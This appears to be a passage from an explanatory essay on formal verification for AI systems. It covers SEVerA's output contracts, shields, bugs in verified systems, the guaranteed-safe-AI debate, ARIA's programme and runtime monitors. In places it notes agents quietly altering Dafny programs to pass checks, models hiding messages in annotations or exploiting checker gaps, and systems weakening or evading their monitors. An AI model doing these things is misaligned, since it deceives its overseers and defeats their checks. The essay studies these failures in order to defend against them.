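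The networks had learned to give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that received the most. A proof can use the weights to calculate the least attention the largest number might get and the most that the other numbers might disturb the copying. It can do this for small groups of numbers instead of complete inputs, which takes far less computation. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which may be well below the true accuracy.

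Gross and co-authors tried 102 proof strategies and tested whether they carried over to networks from 151 separate training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better bounds on accuracy. Because a strategy takes the weights as input, it can be run again each time the network is updated. If the network still works in the same way, the guaranteed accuracy should stay high. If training has replaced the mechanism, the guarantee will still be true but may be too weak to be useful.

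The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors. An explanation accounts for only part of each table of weights, and the rest looks like noise. In practice, most of the noise probably cancels out, but a proof must allow for the case where all of it adds up in the same direction. These allowances accumulate from one stage of the calculation to the next, much as the intervals did in the stacked example.

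Later work extended the method to other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and co-authors analysed a type of layer that the first study had left out, in networks that do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock). Wilson Wu and co-authors studied networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. These networks are tiny compared with Qwen3-8B, and people had to work out how each kind worked before anyone could write a proof.

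### A contract that holds for any weights

One can also leave the network unverified and prove something about the code that handles its output. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, do this for agents whose code and weights may both change. Every call to a model goes through a wrapper with an output contract, which is a condition that the returned value must meet. In outline, the wrapper does this:

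```
repeat up to 5 times:
    ask the model for an output y
    if y meets the contract, return y
    otherwise, add the failed conditions to the next prompt
return fallback(input)
```

Drawing outputs until one passes is called rejection sampling. The fallback is a short program that uses no learned model, and a verifier has proved that it always meets the contract. As with Melo and colleagues' filter, every value that leaves the wrapper meets the contract whatever the model's weights are, even if an adversary chose them.

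In one task, a language model must add annotations, such as loop invariants, to a program in Dafny so that Dafny's verifier can prove it correct. The contract requires the output to be a readable Dafny program that differs from the original only in its annotations. The fallback returns the program unchanged, which satisfies the contract but usually does not help with the proof.

SEVerA builds agents in three stages:

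1. In the search stage, a language model called the planner defines wrappers and writes an agent program that uses them. A later version of the paper makes defining the wrappers a separate stage.
2. In the verification stage, Dafny's verifier checks the fallbacks against their contracts, and then checks the whole program against the user's specification. If a check fails, the planner gets the error and tries again.
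3. In the learning stage, ordinary training adjusts the weights of the models inside the wrappers. It rewards success at the task and outputs that meet the contract without the fallback.

A small example shows all three. The task is to recover a formula f(x) from noisy measurements, given that f(x) is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. The planner first proposed a·x + b, with a and b anywhere between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this because a and b could both be zero. The planner then proposed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. The verifier accepted this because every such formula satisfies both bounds. A wrapper keeps a and d within their ranges whatever the network inside it produces. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

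### Violations and performance

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on annotating Dafny programs, writing mathematical expressions for school word problems (GSM-Symbolic), serving simulated customers (τ²-bench) and recovering formulas. In τ²-bench, the contract requires each action to follow company policy, for example on refunds. The table gives the success rate for the first three tasks, with the rate of violations in brackets:

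| Test | Model alone | Earlier method | SEVerA without contracts | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| τ²-bench, shop | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
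| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | – | 66.0% (0%) |

On the formula task, SEVerA found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. One of the two earlier methods broke the known bounds on test data in about 63% of cases, and the other in about a third.

The findings of zero violations are stronger evidence than test results normally are, because they are backed by a proof for all inputs. The airline test had only about forty conversations, and without the proof, zero violations in forty would be compatible with a true rate of several per cent. The success rates are ordinary test results on small samples. SEVerA's lead over the earlier method on the airline test is about five conversations.

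The contract improves performance even though it restricts the agent, because shortcuts get no credit and the planner has to look for better strategies. Without the contract, some agents quietly altered Dafny programs to make them easier to verify. SEVerA still beat the earlier methods when Banerjee and colleagues left out the cases where the fallback supplied the final output, which were 2.1% of cases on GSM-Symbolic and 21.6% on the airline test. Telling the model which conditions it had failed raised success on HumanEvalDafny from 88.8% to 97.0%.

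Only two of the four tasks tested what happens when weights change, because the Dafny tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, and training on the long τ²-bench conversations would have cost too much. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 53.2% to 66.0%, a gain of about six problems, and violations stayed at zero. The proof would have guaranteed zero violations even if training had ruined the model.

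The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the proof. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the library functions meet their contracts, that the axioms about them are true, and that Dafny's translation into Python is correct. One of their sample axioms is that, for every real x up to 1, a larger exponent never gives a larger power. This is false for x = −1, since (−1)² is 1 and (−1)¹ is −1. The mistake does no harm in the formula example, which never raises a negative number to a power, but a false axiom can let a verifier accept a bad program elsewhere. The guarantee depends just as much on the contract's checker. Earlier checkers for the Dafny task compared programs as plain text and missed some of the alterations. Since the learning stage rewards outputs that pass the check, it could teach a model to exploit such a gap.

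### Shields and the limits of a contract

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, has a similar device called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors, describes it. A shield sits between the learner and its environment and either offers the learner only safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The learner can change in any way without affecting the guarantee. The spending agent's test `p ≤ left` is a very simple shield.

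A shield must account for an action's later effects. Suppose the agent has 100 units left and can sign a deal that requires payments of 30 now and 80 next month. The first payment passes the test but leaves only 70 units for the second. To prevent this, designers calculate in advance the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent within that set. This set is an inductive invariant. A contract on a single call gives the same protection only if its condition also accounts for later effects, for example by counting all the payments the agent has promised.

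Banerjee and colleagues argue that run-time checks such as shields cannot guarantee safety on unseen inputs, whereas SEVerA verifies the program beforehand. This seems too harsh. A shield calculated from a correct model of the environment covers every run in that model. Agent-C, the earlier method in the τ²-bench tests, checks each action at run time and also had no violations. SEVerA itself relies on run-time checks inside its wrappers. It adds a proof that the checks and the surrounding program together meet the user's specification, and a search for programs that also perform well.

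A contract in SEVerA can express any condition that a program can decide from one input and one output in finite time. Such conditions include valid syntax, numerical limits and compliance with rules about earlier actions, if the record of those actions is part of the input. A contract cannot express noninterference, which compares two runs, or properties that depend on how often something happens. It can require an answer to be true, or to conform to certain values, only if somebody can write a program that recognises such answers.

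The unverified model determines everything else. On GSM-Symbolic, about a third of the expressions were wrong, though all were well formed. In the airline test, nearly half the customers did not get what they had asked for, even though every action followed the policy. In the Dafny task, the contract allows any annotations, so a model could use them to pass a hidden message to whoever reads the program next. The guarantee applies only to outputs that go through a wrapper. SEVerA forbids direct calls to a model, and its training changes the weights but not the wrappers. If an agent could edit its own wrappers, each edit would need its own proof.

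## The gap between the proved model and the real machine

Besides axioms like SEVerA's, proofs about running systems rely on assumptions about processors, networks, disks and users. Premise 5 requires all of these to be true of the real machine and its surroundings. Nobody can prove that, but people have traced failures of verified systems in practice to particular assumptions.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

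Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data. They follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, that should keep the copies consistent. Reading the code and testing it under simulated faults turned up 16 bugs:

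| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 | a server applied an old update twice |
| Specification | 2 | a server that carries out a request twice could still pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocol | 0 | – |

Chapar's algorithms were proved correct for a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the connecting code used UDP, an internet standard that can lose or repeat messages. In one test, a client stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. The network then repeated the message containing "NA", and a server applied it again. A third client could now see the reply but not the request it answered, which Chapar is supposed to prevent.

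One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from the verified program itself. When a server came back after a long absence, another server had to list the updates it had missed. The function that made the list called itself once for each update, and after about 500,000 updates it ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover the function's use of stack memory.

The bug in IronFleet's specification shows premise 1 failing. The program did filter out repeated requests, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because their definition of consistency did not cover repeated requests.

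The strongest evidence for verification is that the verified systems had no known bugs in their protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. A sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and do far more. A programmer's mistake can make a verified component violate its specification only if the specification or the verifier also has a gap in the same place, whereas in unverified code the mistake alone is enough.

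The connecting code is usually only a few hundred lines long, so thorough testing is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats network messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors. The toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A gate for a self-modifying system could run such tests whenever a patch changes the connecting code, alongside the proof for everything else.

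### A compiler proved for the wrong processor

Yang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

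One of the 11 was CompCert, the verified compiler. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert produced that instruction with the number −44,432. The model left out this limit, so the translation was correct in the model but invalid on the real processor. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into bytes, rejected the instruction.

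Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, where most optimisation takes place, but found none in CompCert's. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further cases of wrong code. This is good evidence that proofs remove the bugs they cover. Testing is still useful, because Csmith also exposed a mistake in the processor model that proof checking would not have found.

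### What seL4's proofs assume about hardware

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from each other. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the parts written in assembly language, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a faulty C compiler could undermine this proof. Later work for some processors proved that the compiled code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there.

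The hardware still has to be. The main assumptions are:

- the processor and memory behave as their documentation describes, within their rated operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with them;
- the kernel's low-level routines correctly manage the caches and the hardware that translates memory addresses;
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are switched off, trusted or confined by other hardware.

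The assumption about memory can fail under an attack called Rowhammer. In 2014 researchers found that rapidly rereading the same rows of some memory chips can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program that does this reads only memory it is allowed to read, so it obeys every rule in the usual model, but it can still change memory belonging to another program or the kernel. For the spending agent, a flipped bit in U could turn a rejection into an acceptance, even though every patch had a valid proof.

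People cannot fully verify that a chip matches its documentation. Chip designers often use proofs for smaller parts of a design, but they still need to test the larger design on random inputs. One published proof about dividing numbers in a standard format took a computer 7.5 hours to run.

seL4's proofs are still useful despite this gap. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that seL4 and other verified components withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. An attacker who cannot exploit a bug in the kernel's code has to attack the hardware, the unverified software or the people, which is often harder.

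### Proofs about the world outside the computer

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David A. Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes extending such guarantees to what an AI system does in the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. These parts correspond roughly to premises 5, 1 and 4.

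The paper grades the world model, the specification and the verification on separate scales. The lowest grade for a world model is having none. Above that come trained simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that experts have audited, then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top grade needs no particular model because the guarantee holds in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of what people want in any situation, and verification ranges from no measurable guarantee, through kinds of testing, to formal proof. A high grade for one part cannot make up for a low grade in another. For example, a perfect proof about an unreliable simulator only guarantees what happens in the simulator.

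Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises this proposal and an earlier one by Max Tegmark and Omohundro. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could rule out failures caused by bugs in the software, but it could not show that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, about half of which have failed. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

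Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, some of which he had set out with Ben Goldhaber in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he expected much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, along with AI systems far better at mathematics. These expectations are a good reason to invest in formal methods, but they do not answer the point about Mars, because a stronger prover does not make a model of the Martian atmosphere more accurate.

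Dickson also says that the advocates mostly want to guarantee a failure rate of zero. This is only partly fair, since he quotes a proposal to keep the risk from DNA synthesis "below a conservatively specified bound". Ammann likewise wants specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But a limit on probability is calculated from a model, and it can be far too low if the model leaves out a common cause of failure.

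He next objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and adds that the function of much human RNA is unknown and that the necessary calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

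A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposals had asked for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This works for known pathogens, because the machine can check each order against a list without simulating anyone's body, but it does not work for a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dickson's other example, misinformation, seems harder to narrow this way, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

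Even a good model needs data about the current state of the world. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at the same level of detail. Dickson concludes that the data for strong guarantees will not be available soon. However, a proof can cover every state within a range without exact measurements, just as the proof about the division loop covers all values of x and y. Ammann's plan includes models with this kind of uncertainty, where the possible values are known but their probabilities are not. But a range wide enough to include the true state may be too wide to prove anything useful, as happened with the intervals in the stacked neural networks.

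Dickson accepts that AI will probably help people find proofs, but he doubts it will help enough with models and specifications before the dangers arrive. Omohundro later pointed to the reasoning models R1 and o3 as signs that AI would soon make theorem proving and verified software widely available. AI agents' work on the xv6 proof supports this prediction, but finding proofs is the part of the problem Dickson expected to get easier.

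Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on at all. He expects such proofs to need continuous physical inspections. Ammann treats this as an open problem and notes that people need good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in question. The problem is less severe for an owner who runs a self-modifying system on their own computer, because a separate checker can install each approved program itself, though the owner still has to trust the chips.

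Both sides agree that verified software is valuable. Dickson recommends continuing to verify the code of AI systems, especially since these systems may soon run power plants and waterworks, but looking elsewhere for solutions to the largest threats.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has changed

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was to provide quantitative safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. ARIA set aside £18 million for an organisation that would develop the necessary machine learning, and planned tests in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

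In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that general AI systems had improved so quickly that building better tools for them made more sense than training specialised ones. The £18 million went to the tools. ARIA later cancelled the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann took over as director.

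Ammann also gives a political reason. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but timely international agreement now looks less likely. ARIA adds that the programme had hoped dangerous AI capabilities might not become openly available, and that this hope proved wrong. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by helping AI agents produce verified software.

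Under its plan of May 2026, the programme aims to develop a shared language for models that combine software, physical processes and neural networks, and a database that stores a theorem only after checking its proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them.

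A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of how these chains operate. The team is now working with industrial partners. Such models cannot support a guarantee about real deliveries until people have checked them against real deliveries, and people must repeat the check whenever suppliers or routes change.

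The change of direction makes premise 5 easier to meet, because software security depends less on models of the physical world than running an energy network does. It also leaves the most ambitious claims of guaranteed safe AI largely untested.

### Changes that take a system outside its model

People can test a fixed program's assumptions under the conditions in which it normally runs, but a self-modifying system can move to new conditions with every change. Suppose the proofs about the spending agent take as an axiom that buying an item at a listed price p takes exactly p units from the owner's account. The first version buys only from local shops, where this is true. A later version compares prices worldwide. It still tests `p ≤ left` and adds p to `spent`, so there is a correct proof from the axiom that it obeys the cap, and U accepts it. But foreign purchases incur a 20% customs duty.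 If the agent spends its whole budget abroad, `spent` reaches 100 while the account loses 120 units.

The checker accepted only valid proofs. Each one shows that a version obeys the cap if the model's assumptions are true. U checks this for every new version, but nobody rechecks the assumptions, and the new version's behavior made them false.

The agent's search for better deals makes this more likely. A shop that adds charges later can list lower prices, so an agent that gets better at finding low listed prices will choose such shops more often. Each change that the agent measures as an improvement can therefore make it encounter more cases where the axiom is false.

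Robots have the same problem because their hardware changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from practice, mostly by handling objects. Practice wears down grippers, and calibration drifts, so sensor readings gradually stop matching the true values. A robot may mistake a light touch for a secure grip, and a method it learned for recovering from a failed grasp may not work with a replacement gripper. The review finds no physical study that has yet isolated gains from truly recursive improvement, so these problems already arise in simpler kinds of learning.

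For example, suppose a robot arm must never squeeze an object with a force above 10 newtons:

```
assumed of the sensor:    true force ≤ reading + 1
proved of the program:    reading ≤ 9
therefore:                true force ≤ 10
```

A new version practises ten times as often, and its proof still passes. The extra practice wears the sensor until it reads 3 newtons too low. The program still stops at a reading of 9 newtons, but the true force is now 12. The old version might have run for years before causing this much wear, so its successful record is weak evidence that the assumption will hold for the new one.

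One remedy is to include the tested conditions in the property that every version must keep. The owners could require the agent to buy only from shops on an approved list, and the robot to stay within set limits on speed and grasps per day. U would then reject the patch for foreign shops until somebody had checked what those shops charge and extended the list. The system loses some autonomy, because it needs outside approval for any new tool or environment. The remedy also covers only assumptions that people have written down, and some of these can fail without any patch, for example when a local shop starts adding a delivery fee.

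### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

Another remedy is to keep checking the assumptions while the system runs. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare new observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies that might affect safety. It also includes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a single proof that covers all three. For the spending agent, a monitor could read the bank balance after each purchase and block further purchases if the balance fell by more than the listed price.

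Such a monitor detects a failure only after it has begun. If the agent's first foreign purchase has a listed price of 100 units, the account has already lost 120 when the monitor reacts. A reserve helps if somebody knows how large the error can be. If no charge can exceed the listed price by more than 50%, the agent can stay within 100 units by treating every price as 50% higher than listed. But the 50% limit is an assumption about the world, and the reserve makes the agent reject some purchases it could afford.

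A monitor also needs information from a source that does not share the fault. A monitor that relies on the robot's worn force sensor receives a normal value of 9 newtons, so the robot would need a second sensor or a regular test with a known weight. Luo and colleagues warn that automated checks of whether a grasp succeeded can miss anything they do not measure, and that the robot may then learn to repeat the faulty action. An ordinary monitor cannot observe some failures at all, such as a leak through a side channel.

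Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will stop the system about nine times a day. The owners may then raise the threshold and miss real faults. A monitor can also miss slow changes. If it compares each day's sensor error only with the previous day's, and ignores differences below 0.1 newtons, the sensor can drift by almost 3 newtons in a month without an alarm. Comparing each reading with a fixed reference avoids this.

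Like the checker, the monitor must also be outside the system's control, since a system that gets more reward when nothing interrupts it has an incentive to weaken the monitor or choose actions the monitor cannot detect. Like the filter of Melo and colleagues, the monitor needs a safe default, and a robot holding something heavy above a person may not have one. Reverting to an earlier version may not help either. As Luo and colleagues point out, restoring old software does not repair a damaged object, and the old version's proof may assume a sensor that has not worn out.
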